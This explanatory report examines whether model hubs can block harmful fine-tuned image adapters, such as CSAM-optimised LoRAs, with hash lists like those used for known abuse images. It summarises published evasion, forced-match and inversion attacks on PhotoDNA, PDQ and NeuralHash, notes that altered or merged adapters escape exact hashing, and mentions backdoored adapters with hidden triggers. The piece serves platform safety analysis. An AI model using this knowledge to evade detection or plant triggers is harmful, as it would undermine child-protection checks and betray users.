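# Can model hubs detect harmful fine-tuned adapters the way platforms detect known abuse images?

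## How known-image matching works, and what a model hub would have to match

Hash matching is the main way online platforms find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes AI-generated images as well as photographs and videos. A program turns each uploaded file into a short code, called a hash, and looks for it in a shared list of hashes of material that trained people have already judged illegal. The platform does not need to keep a copy of the illegal picture, and its staff do not need to look at it. In 2009, Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, a hash still used for this purpose.

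People now share image-generating models on public websites, along with small add-on files that specialize those models. Some of the add-ons are made to produce CSAM. A site that hosts models would like to block them the way a photo site blocks a known photo, but model files are very different from pictures, and only some parts of the image-matching system work for them.

### From a verified image to a report

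The image system starts with a person looking at a file. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, runs one of the main hash lists. According to its *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, it has 17 analysts who search for material and handle public reports, 14 assessors who grade images and videos, and a separate quality team of five. An assessor decides whether the file is criminal under UK law and records how severe it is. If the file is criminal, software then creates a hash and adds it to the list. In 2025 the IWF assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from a UK police database, and a significant proportion turned out not to be criminal, often because nobody could be certain that they showed a child.

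At the end of 2025 the list held 3,224,085 hashes, 3,049,074 of them for images and the rest for videos, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. A year earlier IWF had put the total at 2,883,015. Fifty-four member organizations subscribed to it in 2025. Interpol and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), among others, keep their own lists.

The platform's part is mostly automatic. It hashes every upload with the same function that produced the list, then checks the result against the list. If there is a match, the platform can remove the file "without anyone having to see it first", according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). In practice, people still check some matches. The fullest description of how much checking a regulator expects concerns intimate images shared without consent, not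 CSAM. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes verified hashes, which somebody confirmed before listing, from unverified ones. A platform that trusts its technology enough may act immediately on a match with a verified hash. The first match with an unverified hash must be reviewed. The platform must also reconsider its settings at least every six months and record in writing how it chose them.

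Confirmed CSAM then goes to the authorities or to a body that works with them. In the United States that body is NCMEC. Its CyberTipline is a central reporting system and a hub for sharing hashes with companies, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*.

### Exact codes and approximate codes

IWF staff create four types of hash for each criminal image: MD5, SHA-1, SHA-256 and PhotoDNA. The first three are cryptographic hashes, which match only when two files are identical. PhotoDNA is a perceptual hash, designed to change little when an image is edited but still looks much the same.

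Even a small change to a file gives it a completely different cryptographic hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs only in its capital letter, begins 185f8db3. The same happens to a photograph when one pixel changes. A match is therefore very strong evidence that two files are the same, but a mismatch is almost no evidence that two pictures are different.

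Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) gives a simple example of a perceptual hash. The program turns the picture gray, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid of squares. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the average of all the squares and 0 for each darker one, which produces a 25-bit code. To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions where their codes differ, a number called the Hamming distance, and reports a match if the count is no higher than a chosen threshold. In the table below, the top code is Ofcom's, and the other two are invented for comparison.

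| Picture | Code | Bits that differ | Match at a threshold of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | 0 | Yes |
| Same image, lightly edited | 01000 01010 01110 01111 11010 | 2 | Yes |
| Unrelated image | 10110 00111 01000 11010 10010 | 13 | No |

Raising the threshold catches more heavily edited copies, but it also starts to match unrelated images. At a threshold of 13, the unrelated picture in the table would match.

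A 25-bit code would be far too short for a real list. If each bit of an unrelated picture's code were a coin flip, the code would fall within 4 bits of any given entry about once in 2,200 tries. Each innocent upload would therefore produce roughly 1,500 false matches against a list of 3.2 million entries. With a 64-bit code, the length of several common perceptual hashes, and the same threshold, only about one innocent upload in 8 million would match anything. The true rate is higher because the bits of real pictures aren't random (many pictures have a bright sky above dark ground). For any kind of file, a longer list needs a more distinctive code.

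Ofcom considers perceptual hashes very good at matching images after ordinary changes, such as a new format, mild compression or a small added logo. They are less reliable against deliberate attacks, several of which researchers have published. Nobody knows how to convert a list from one hash function to another, so adopting a better function requires hashing the original files again, and most companies cannot legally hold those files. The IWF can, and it lets safety companies compute their own hashes from its images inside a secure environment, as described in IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*.

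The system finds only known images, so a newly made abuse image passes because it isn't on any list. Perceptual hashing compares how two whole pictures look, without identifying what they show. In Ofcom's example, two very different photos of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photos of different hamburgers might.

In November 2026, Ofcom finalized rules that would also require large platforms to look for CSAM that nobody has seen or hashed before, though only in content that users share publicly, as Martin reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026). The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Hash matching cannot find new images, so platforms would need software that judges what a picture shows.

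### What people upload to a model hub

A model hub is a site where users upload and download AI models. Hugging Face is the best known, and Civitai specializes in image generation. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) treat hubs as a new form of platform for user-generated content, with the awkward difference that a model can contain content but is also a tool. It may reproduce material from its training data, and people can use it in ways its maker never planned.

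In 2022, a researcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, to Hugging Face. The company's chief executive at first proposed leaving it online with more disclaimers and with the one-click features switched off. The staff eventually blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool". People reached this decision by arguing about one famous model, a process that does not scale to a site with hundreds of thousands of users.

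Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. A base model is a general model that later work starts from, such as Stable Diffusion for images. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A user can share the result on a hub as a checkpoint, a file that holds all the weights, or as an adapter, a much smaller file that holds only a compressed version of the changes to the weights. The most common kind of adapter is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

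The saving comes from a piece of linear algebra. Take one layer of a model that turns 768 numbers into 768 other numbers. Its weights form a square table, or matrix, W, with 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. Fine-tuning the layer in the ordinary way may change every entry, so the table of changes, ΔW, is just as large. A LoRA instead builds the change from two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

Here B has 768 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 768 columns. The number 16 is the rank. Each matrix holds 12,288 numbers, so the adapter stores 24,576 for this layer, about 4% of the original count. At two bytes per number, that takes about 49 kilobytes, against 1.2 megabytes for the full layer. When the model runs on an input x, the layer computes Wx + B(Ax). A reduces the 768 input numbers to 16, B expands those to 768, and the layer adds the result to its normal output. The base model's weights don't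 change. A real adapter does this for many layers.

The adapter can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. This is enough to teach a model a subject, a style, an identity or a type of content, according to *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026).

An adapter does nothing without its base model, and a moderator who opens the file sees tables of decimals that don't show what the adapter was for. Hubs therefore typically rely on the uploader's description and tags, on user reports and on inspecting what the model produces, according to *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. Uploaders control the description and tags, so they can use them to hide an adapter's purpose.

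### Which adapters a hub may want to stop

The most serious case is an adapter specialized for illegal images. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes LoRA as the technique behind the rapid spread of AI-generated CSAM, because it cut the skill, time and money needed to customize a model. On one dark-web forum that IWF analysts examined in December 2025, users could choose among 202 models. Small files are also easy to share and work offline, and removing one from a hub does not delete copies that people have already downloaded, which is a reason to catch such a file at upload.

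A hub may also want to stop adapters that copy a real person's likeness without consent. The two categories overlap, since some of the models on that forum reproduced identified abuse victims, child actors and influencers. But an adapter's weights don't show whether the person agreed to it, so an adapter of a consenting actor is technically the same kind of file as one of a classmate who knows nothing about it. A detector could at most establish that an adapter depicts a particular person, and somebody would then have to find out whether that person agreed.

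An adapter can also contain a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until a particular input, the trigger, appears, and then does what its maker trained it to do. The victim is the person who downloads the adapter in good faith, whereas someone who downloads a CSAM adapter usually knows what it is for. Detecting a hidden trigger does not prove that an adapter is harmful. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes LoRA-FP, a method that plants a trigger in an adapter so that a model's owner can later prove ownership. The survey points out that attackers who spread backdoors through adapters use essentially the same mechanism.

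Malware scanning checks model files for harmful code that would run when a user opens them. Detecting harmful adapters is a different problem, because an adapter can contain no code and still hold weights trained to produce illegal images.

### Three questions for a detector

Recognizing an exact copy of a known file is the easy part. SHA-256 works on any file, so a hub can hash an adapter exactly as a photo site hashes a photo, and lists of banned models already exist. Exact hashing has the same weakness for models as for images, because saving a model in another format can completely change the file's hash without changing what the model does.

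Perceptual hashes detect altered copies of known images, and a model hub would need a similar way to detect altered copies of known models. An image counts as a copy if it looks the same to a person. Weights have no equivalent test, so a researcher has to decide what two models must share to count as copies, whether that is similar weight values, similar behavior or a common origin.

Some of the relevant research is on model provenance, which means determining whether one model derives from another. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses a hard case in which an investigator sees only the images an online service produces and wants to know whether the model behind it is a known base model, a LoRA adaptation of it or something unrelated. A hub has the advantage of holding the file, but it has to recognize a copy of one specific banned adapter.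 Knowing that an adapter derives from Stable Diffusion doesn't help, because harmless adapters derive from it too.

Checking whether an unknown model does something harmful has no counterpart in hash matching. It resembles the newer demand that platforms find CSAM nobody has seen before. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes the hub's position. The uploader controls the training and may leave out or obscure the description, trigger words and sample images. The moderator can inspect the weights of the adapter and its base model and run both, but doesn't have the training data, trigger words or any reference images. For CSAM, a hub would also want its answer without generating the images in question.

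A list of known files can't show whether a model that nobody has examined is harmful. A SHA-256 match links an upload to a file that a person has already examined, but a detector for unknown models produces a score, and someone has to decide how high a score justifies taking the file down.

### How to read the error rates

Recall is the share of harmful items that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Both are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags everything has perfect recall.

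*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) tests Gaussian probing, a method that assesses an adapter without producing any images, on adapters for three open image models. The method detected every CSAM adapter in the test. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. For FLUX.1-dev, it wrongly flagged 4.21% of ordinary adapters and 1.90% of those made for lawful adult content.

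Whether a 4.21% false positive rate is acceptable depends on how rare the harmful files are. Suppose a hub receives 10,000 ordinary adapters for FLUX.1-dev in a month, and five CSAM ones. The detector would flag all five along with about 421 innocent ones, so only about 1 flag in 85 would be correct. In its draft code, Ofcom asks platforms to balance precision, the share of flags that are correct, against recall. A team of moderators could review 426 adapters in a month, but deleting them all automatically or reporting all their uploaders to the police would be indefensible.

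Many papers summarize a detector's performance with a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose three harmful adapters score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful adapter scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless adapter, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

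The AUROC does not depend on any threshold, so it is useful for comparing methods but less useful to a hub. In the same example, flagging everything above 0.35 catches all three harmful adapters and one of the four harmless ones. To avoid flagging that harmless adapter, the hub would have to raise the threshold above 0.8 and miss two of the three harmful ones. With thousands of harmless uploads for every harmful one, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can still raise more false alarms than a hub's moderators can handle. A more useful measure for a hub is the detector's recall at a false-positive rate low enough for staff to check every flag.

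## Hash lists of banned models already in use

At least two companies already use hashes to block banned models. Civitai uses them on its hub, and Invoke uses them on models its customers supply. Invoke sells an online image-generation service and also releases free software that people run themselves. Both companies have reported their results to Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit that makes detection tools and keeps its own list of model hashes. The results suggest that people try to re-upload banned files unchanged, but they provide much less information about how many harmful models get through.

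### Thorn's list and Civitai's list

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with Civitai, Hugging Face and several other organizations, sets out the idea of blocking models this way. It divides image and video models into those that cannot produce CSAM, those that produce it when a user asks or occasionally by accident, and those optimized to produce it. Thorn advises hubs never to host the optimized models. If a general model can produce CSAM, a hub can withhold it until the developer fixes it, or let people run it only on the hub's servers, where the hub can filter their requests.

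The cryptographic hashes of some models optimized for CSAM are already known, and Thorn advises removing every file that matches one. Companies can ask Thorn for its list of hashes, which it says covers only a subset of the models that exist. Thorn also called on the industry to build a shared list, and said that how well the measure works would depend on trusted sources of hashes.

A list of every model that can produce CSAM would include Stable Diffusion 1.5, a well-known base model, and the models derived from it, including a great many harmless fine-tunes. In 2024 Thorn described the models on its list only as known to be capable of producing CSAM. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's first annual report on what AI companies have done, describes a narrower list of models verified as optimized for CSAM, for example by fine-tuning on it.

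Invoke checks every uploaded model against Thorn's list. When Thorn adds entries, Invoke also rechecks the models that customers have already uploaded to its online service.

When Civitai flags a model as a problem, it takes the model down, adds its hash to an internal list and automatically blocks later uploads of the same file. It also checks the models already on the site against the list every day, to find copies uploaded before the hash was added. Portnoff (2024) noted in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* that Civitai still wasn't checking its existing models in October 2024. The daily check first appeared in the report for January 2025.

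Civitai was matching models by hash before it could match images against the industry's CSAM lists. At the time of the annual report, it had an internal database of images it had removed but was still trying to get a PhotoDNA license so that it could use NCMEC's list.

### What the counts include

The annual report covers April 2024 to April 2025, when Civitai blocked 380 attempts to upload a model optimized for CSAM and removed 258 such models already on its site. Invoke recorded no blocked uploads and no removals. The companies supplied these figures, and Thorn did not audit them. In August 2026, Thorn's index of progress reports (Thorn, 2025) listed no later report.

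Civitai gave earlier figures in two of Thorn's quarterly reports, one from October 2024 and one for January 2025 (Portnoff, 2025, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*). All the totals in the table start from April 2024, when Civitai joined Thorn's program.

| What Civitai counted | By October 2024 | By January 2025 | By April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts to upload a model optimized for CSAM | More than 400 | Not given | 380 |
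| Hosted models removed because they were optimized for CSAM | 5 to 10 a month | 183 | 258 |
| Hosted models removed because they could produce CSAM or other sexually exploitative material | 5 to 10 a month | 198 | 282 |
| Models from the row above that Civitai put back after changes | 1 | 15 | 15 |

The first row can't be right, because a running total can't fall from more than 400 to 380. Civitai gave no number in January because it was changing how it tracked blocked uploads, and the 380 may be a recount. These figures aren't reliable evidence of a trend.

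At 5 to 10 removals a month, Civitai would have removed between 30 and 60 models by the end of October, but the second row shows a total of 183 three months later. The new daily job is a likely reason, since the first search of a large collection should find a backlog of old copies. However, Portnoff gives no cause, and the October figure was only an estimate.

The third row counts 282 models that Civitai took down after discovering that they *could* produce CSAM or other material that sexually exploits children, whatever their makers had intended. Civitai changed 15 of them to prevent this and put them back, which would make no sense for models built to produce CSAM. The 258 removed models were optimized for CSAM, so many of them are probably also among the 282, but Portnoff and Simpson don't state the overlap. Adding the two figures to get 540 harmful models would probably count many of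 them twice.

The figure of 380 blocked uploads counts attempts, so one user trying the same file 20 times would add 20 to it. Nobody outside Civitai knows how many people or different models were involved. The reports describe no other automatic block on uploading these models, so the attempts were presumably all exact copies of files on Civitai's list. If so, people do try to re-upload unchanged copies of banned models, and hash matching stops them.

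Invoke's zeros are harder to interpret. Over the same period, Invoke detected 3,302 requests for sexually exploitative material involving children and reported them to NCMEC, yet it says no customer has ever tried to upload a model on Thorn's list to its online service. People who have such a model may prefer to run it on their own computers, away from a company that monitors requests. Customers may also have uploaded harmful models that weren't on the list, which these figures wouldn't include. Invoke's free software uses the list too, but the company receives no data from it and so can't count matches there.

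### How a model gets onto a list

Someone has to find a harmful model before it can be listed, and on Civitai that is usually a user. Reporting a model takes a longer form than reporting a picture, and the user must supply evidence, including proof that the model itself generated the offending content. This requirement is reasonable because people often combine a base model with several adapters, so a picture alone doesn't show which file was responsible, and a user with a grudge could report a rival's harmless model.

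Between April 2024 and April 2025, Civitai received 13,156 user reports about models and sexual material involving children, or about 47 for each of the 282 models it removed. The other reports weren't necessarily wrong, because many users may report the same model and Civitai can respond in ways other than removal. But a hub that added every reported model to its list without checking would probably ban many innocent files.

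Checking the list's entries matters more for cryptographic hashes than for perceptual ones, because a wrong entry is practically the only way a harmless upload could be blocked. Comparing a million innocent uploads with a list of a thousand models takes a billion comparisons. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible codes, so the chance of even one accidental match is about 1 in 10⁶⁸. Thorn recommends that companies let users appeal decisions, and an appeal over a blocked model would depend on whether the model belonged on the list.

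A list also gives no protection the first time a model appears. Civitai reviews a model's tags, filenames, description and sample images for signs of minors, but at the time of the annual report it did not test what a new model could produce before hosting it. It acknowledged that this could delay the discovery of harmful models, and it planned to start generating test images from new models automatically. In the meantime, a harmful model with an innocent description could stay up for anyone to download until somebody noticed what it did and reported it.

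The reporting process is part of the detection system, because a model's hash is unlikely to reach a list if victims can't easily report the model. On July 30, 2026, US Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to the chief executive of Hugging Face to ask, among other things, how a person can notify the company that a model it hosts was used to make intimate images of them. Hassan (2026) asked for an answer by August 20.

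### From Civitai to Hugging Face

The best-documented case of banned models moving between hubs involves models of real people, not CSAM. In May 2025, Civitai announced a ban on models designed to reproduce real people. It cited pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The site gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models, and some users organized an archive in that time by downloading the models and uploading them again to Hugging Face.

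A few weeks later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face. They had generic names such as "LORA" or "Test model", and their pages did not show whom they depicted, so searching the site for a celebrity's name would not have found them.

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had collected data from Civitai for a study and gave the reporter a spreadsheet of models that Civitai had deleted. It listed each model's name, its old link and the SHA-256 hash that Civitai used to identify the file. The archivists had built a website where people could look up a deleted model by any of these three and find links to copies on Hugging Face. The reporter entered the researchers' data into that website and followed the links.

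The reporter relied on archivists, who had matched each banned model to its copies. The case involved hashes, but the reporter did not hash the files on Hugging Face and compare the results with the spreadsheet, the way a hub would check files against a list. The article does not specify whether the lookups used hashes, names or old links.

The copies were probably identical to the originals. The archivists wanted to preserve the models, so they had no obvious reason to alter them, and a website that lets people search by the original hash suggests that they cared about tracking exact files. Someone could easily check by hashing the 5,000 copies and looking for each hash in the spreadsheet, but 404 Media reported no such test, so the share of exact copies is unknown.

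If the files were identical, Hugging Face could have found them easily. Calling a model "Test model" hides it from a search but leaves its SHA-256 hash unchanged, because a file's name is not part of its contents. The researchers' spreadsheet was in effect a ready-made hash list, which a hub could have used to check its whole collection without opening any model or knowing whom it depicted.

It would not have found every banned model. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, so the 5,000 copies are at most about a tenth of them. The archivists were still adding more when the article appeared, and the reporter could find only copies that the archivists had linked.

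Hugging Face would also have had to decide to remove the re-uploaded models. Its rules banned sexual content made without explicit consent but did not explicitly prohibit models of real people. Two of the models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might use those for satire. Most depicted female celebrities, and 404 Media had previously reported that people used such models to make sexual images without consent. A hub that adopted Civitai's list would also adopt Civitai's policy, including a decision Civitai made partly to keep its payment processors. A list limited to models optimized for producing CSAM avoids most of this disagreement, since hubs have no legitimate reason to host them.

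Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions. The models were still online more than a week after the article, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that in June 2026 the site was still hosting tools explicitly intended for making fake nude images of named American politicians. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* audited the site's image-editing apps that summer. These later tools may be unrelated to the Civitai archive, so they are not evidence about re-uploading. Hugging Face helped write Thorn's 2024 recommendations, but it isn't among the companies that agreed to report their progress to Thorn, and those reports contain no Hugging Face figures to compare with Civitai's.

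### Altered copies and new models

If someone uploads a banned model with even one byte changed, or a harmful model that nobody has listed yet, exact matching misses it and the hub records an ordinary upload. The count of 380 blocked attempts leaves out these misses, so it cannot be used to calculate recall.

Civitai would have reported the same 380 attempts whether its list caught most of the models optimized for CSAM or only a few of them. If 20 others had got past the list during the year, it would have caught 380 of 400 attempts, a recall of 95%. If 3,800 had got past, its recall would have been about 9%. The 258 models Civitai removed later show that some had got onto the site, but they don't establish the list's recall. Some may have been there since before the list existed, and others may have been new models that no list could have included. Neither number includes harmful models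 that nobody has found.

A report by Europol, the EU's police agency, gives some evidence of how quickly new files appear (Europol, 2026). The report, which the Council of the European Union circulated in March 2026, covers people who make AI-generated CSAM. It describes dark web communities in which the more skilled members improve models, update them and share them again. The more popular a model is, the more adapters people make for it. In October 2025, a group at Interpol found that users of these forums mentioned hundreds of adapters and other models, and Europol expects the number to grow exponentially.

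Each update to an adapter changes its hash. If a maker releases five versions and investigators obtain only the second, the list will miss the other four, however similar they are. Image lists have this problem much less, because photographs of abuse don't get new versions every few months, and a perceptual hash can often match an edited copy to the original.

Turning Interpol's findings into a hash list would also take work. The group compiled an overview of models that users had mentioned, but a file's hash can't be computed from the model's name. Somebody would have to obtain each file, confirm what it was for and share its hash with the hubs. The names are of limited use to a moderator, given how easily the Civitai archivists replaced theirs.

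Europol's report covers dark-web forums and doesn't establish how many of these files reach a public hub. Europol finds that the people who run such models usually start out in open communities such as Civitai and Hugging Face. But forum members also advise each other to run models only on their own computers and warn against online generators. Much of the sharing may therefore happen where no hub's upload check applies. That would fit Invoke's zeros, although it is hard to tell from one company.

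Making a new adapter is not difficult either. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of publicly shared models for imitating real people, found that training one takes little time, few pictures and a consumer-grade computer. If a hub removes an adapter of a person and blocks its hash, someone with the same pictures can train another. The new adapter will have different weights and a different hash, and it may produce just as good a likeness. People can also merge existing models into new ones, as Thorn noted in 2024, and a merged model doesn't match the hash of any of its parts.

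The people in the Civitai case may also have been unusually easy to catch, because they were archivists who worked openly and tried to keep faithful copies. As far as anyone has reported, Hugging Face did not check their files by hash. If it had started blocking by hash, some of them would have given up and others would have had a reason to alter their files. A hub would probably find the most matches when it first checked its existing collection against a shared list, because people uploaded those files before they had any reason to change them. To recognize altered files uploaded later, the hub would need a fingerprint that still matches after the weights are changed.

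## How image hashes hold up under deliberate attack

Image platforms already use perceptual hashes, fingerprints that tolerate changes to an image, and researchers have been trying to break them for years. Most of their tests involve Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the best known; Meta's PDQ, released in 2019 for anyone to use; and Apple's NeuralHash. Apple built NeuralHash for a 2021 plan to check customers' photos as they were uploaded to iCloud, but withdrew the plan after heavy criticism. In most published tests, attempts to defeat these functions nearly always succeeded.

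Hash functions can fail under attack in at least three ways. In an evasion attack, someone alters a listed image until it no longer matches. In a forced match, someone alters a harmless picture until it matches a listed one, perhaps to get an innocent person reported or to swamp moderators with false alarms. In an inversion attack, someone reconstructs part of a picture from its hash alone. That would be a serious problem because organizations share hashes to avoid sharing the pictures.

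The results also depend on how much access the tester has to the hash function. A tester with black-box access can submit pictures and read their hashes, but doesn't know how the function works. A tester with white-box access does know, and can calculate which edits to a picture will change its hash. PDQ's design is public, researchers have extracted NeuralHash from Apple devices, and a program that behaves like PhotoDNA leaked in 2021, so secrecy protects these functions less than it once did. The researchers who ran the tests used ordinary photographs, which a hash function processes in the same way as illegal ones.

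### The early attacks

In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020), Facebook researchers Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer made tiny pixel changes that forced exact hash matches between nearly every pair of pictures they tried. They had white-box access to the hashing function.

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), at Imperial College London, ran the first large test of evasion in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*. They had only black-box access but could make as many queries as they needed. They tested PDQ and four simpler functions in ten rounds of 1,000 photographs each. Every altered photograph escaped PDQ, and the attack failed on only one picture across all five functions.

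Jain and colleagues measured how visible the changes were by calculating the typical change to a pixel, on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white. At the loosest PDQ threshold they tried, 73.4% of the pictures evaded detection with a change of 0.10 or less, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They call changes of this size imperceptible. The other pictures also evaded detection, but needed larger changes. PDQ seemed to require the most visible changes of the five functions.

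A platform could respond by loosening its threshold, but the false alarms soon become unmanageable. Jain and colleagues estimated the effect of checking a list of 100,000 banned images against WhatsApp's traffic, which was 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. If two PDQ hashes counted as a match when they differed in up to 70 of their 256 bits, the system would wrongly flag about a million images a day. At 90 bits, it would wrongly flag 1.6 billion, more than a third of the images shared.

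Adding the altered copies to the list doesn't work well either. The team made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures. The hashes of each picture's versions differed from one another by about the matching threshold, so listing one version gives little protection against the others.

Forcing matches on PhotoDNA was harder at first. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues tried to force matches between 30 randomly chosen pairs of photographs, with black-box access to PDQ and the leaked PhotoDNA program. They succeeded on all 30 pairs for PDQ, and could make the PDQ hashes of two unrelated pictures identical, though this left a lot of visible noise. For PhotoDNA they report 17 of 30 in one set of runs and up to 90% with variants of the attack, at about four hours per picture. They also showed altered versions of a photograph of a boat that evaded PhotoDNA, which proves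 that evasion is possible but gives no success rate.

### Faster attacks in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the attacks no longer needed much computing power. *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) used one general method against all three functions and an older function, pHash. The researchers had black-box access to PDQ and the leaked PhotoDNA program, and white-box access to NeuralHash. All 50 of their test photographs evaded every function. They also tried to force matches between 50 pairs of images, and succeeded every time for PDQ and PhotoDNA and 92% to 98% of the time for NeuralHash.

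A looser matching threshold makes evasion harder, because the altered picture's hash has to move further from the original's, but it makes a forced match easier. A PhotoDNA hash consists of 144 numbers from 0 to 255, and one way to compare two hashes is to add up the differences between corresponding numbers. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a threshold of 3,855, which allows an average difference of about 27 per number. To test forced matches under a stricter threshold, they repeated them at 1,800, which Prokos and colleagues had used, and still succeeded every time. Each picture took about half an hour on an ordinary desktop processor.

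Zhang and colleagues say they put success and speed ahead of image quality. Their altered pictures still show the original content, but by their own comparison, those in the stricter PhotoDNA test changed more than twice as much as in the earlier work. As in the Imperial test, PDQ required the most visible changes.

An altered picture that no longer matches its original's entry on a list can still match another entry by accident. When Zhang and colleagues checked such pictures against lists of 1,000 to 50,000 images, very few matched anything, although accidental matches became more common as the list grew. The IWF's list has about 60 times as many images as the largest list in this test, so more of the altered pictures would presumably match it by accident.

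The most damaging result for PhotoDNA appeared in March 2026, in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026). Researchers could already run the leaked program but had no mathematical description of it. Deryck and colleagues worked out a description that produced the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large database of test images. They used it to evade matching, force near-matches and force exact matches on a large and varied set of pictures. The attacks had success rates at or close to 100% and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. They describe the pictures that evaded matching as high-quality and perceptually identical to the originals.

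These results weaken an assumption that platforms could reasonably make in 2023, that few people would bother to force a match. One forced match then took four hours on a good graphics card and might fail. An attack that takes a minute on a laptop still requires someone to obtain or write the software, but after that each additional picture takes almost no effort.

### What a hash reveals about the picture

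Inversion would harm victims of abuse the most. Take It Down, a service run by NCMEC, lets people report sexual images taken of them when they were under 18. The person's device computes a PDQ hash of each image and sends only the hash. In 2023 the service received more than 48,000 reports containing 89,000 hashes. It tells users that nobody can recreate their pictures from the hashes.

Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, tested that promise with celebrity portraits. They trained an image generator on 1,000 portraits and their hashes, then gave it the hashes of other portraits. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. For PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and one simpler function, the reconstructions showed the original's hair color, hair length, face shape and some of the background. PhotoDNA,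 which has the longest hash, arguably gave the best reconstructions. Hawkes and colleagues conclude that organizations should protect hashes almost as carefully as the pictures themselves.

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, tested inversion, which tries to reconstruct an image from its hash, on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and a varied collection of photographs. They had some success with the digits and faces, but only from PhotoDNA hashes, and they could not recognize the original person in any reconstructed face. They recovered nothing meaningful for the varied photographs. A realistic face is little evidence by itself that inversion worked, because a generator trained only on portraits will produce a plausible face from any hash.

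Deryck and colleagues have since recovered the rough shapes in a picture from its PhotoDNA hash, which contradicts the designer's claim that the hash is irreversible. They did not recover the photograph itself. A rough outline, a hair color and some background might still mean more to someone who knows the victim than to a stranger, but none of these studies tested that.

### Errors on pictures that nobody altered

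Perceptual hashes also produce errors when no one is attacking them. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities and looked for different pictures that matched and near-identical pictures that didn't. They found at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates that should have matched.

Microsoft has not disclosed the threshold it uses for PhotoDNA, so they took a stricter and a looser one from earlier research.

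| Function and setting | False matches between different pictures | Near-duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical hashes only | 12 | 64.7% |
| PhotoDNA, stricter threshold | 1 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, looser threshold | 32 | 17.8% |

NeuralHash's miss rate would be lower in Apple's planned system, which also accepted hashes that were close but not identical. The miss rates for both functions may also be too high because some of the "near-duplicates" are separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose, and a perceptual hash is meant to recognize copies of one photograph.

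Faces seem to cause many of the false matches. The same test on photographs without people produced no false matches for either function. Heavily blurring the faces, as offenders might do in abuse images to hide their identity, raised NeuralHash's false matches from 12 to 270.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a set of 100 million face photographs, between 0.51% and 16.1% would falsely match at least one other photograph under PhotoDNA, depending on the threshold. These percentages don't give a platform's false-match rate, because a platform compares each upload with a list of banned images. A collection of 202,599 pictures contains about 20.5 billion possible pairs, and the stricter threshold produced one false match among them. At that rate, a list of three million entries would wrongly match about one upload in 7,000 if all the uploads and listed images were close-up portraits.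 This figure is crude because it rests on a single match, and real uploads are much more varied.

Even so, it is far from the rate usually quoted for PhotoDNA, at most one false positive in 50 billion. The European Commission repeated that number in 2023. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, it comes from a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, and the report doesn't explain how he arrived at it.

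### What Apple and Microsoft confirmed

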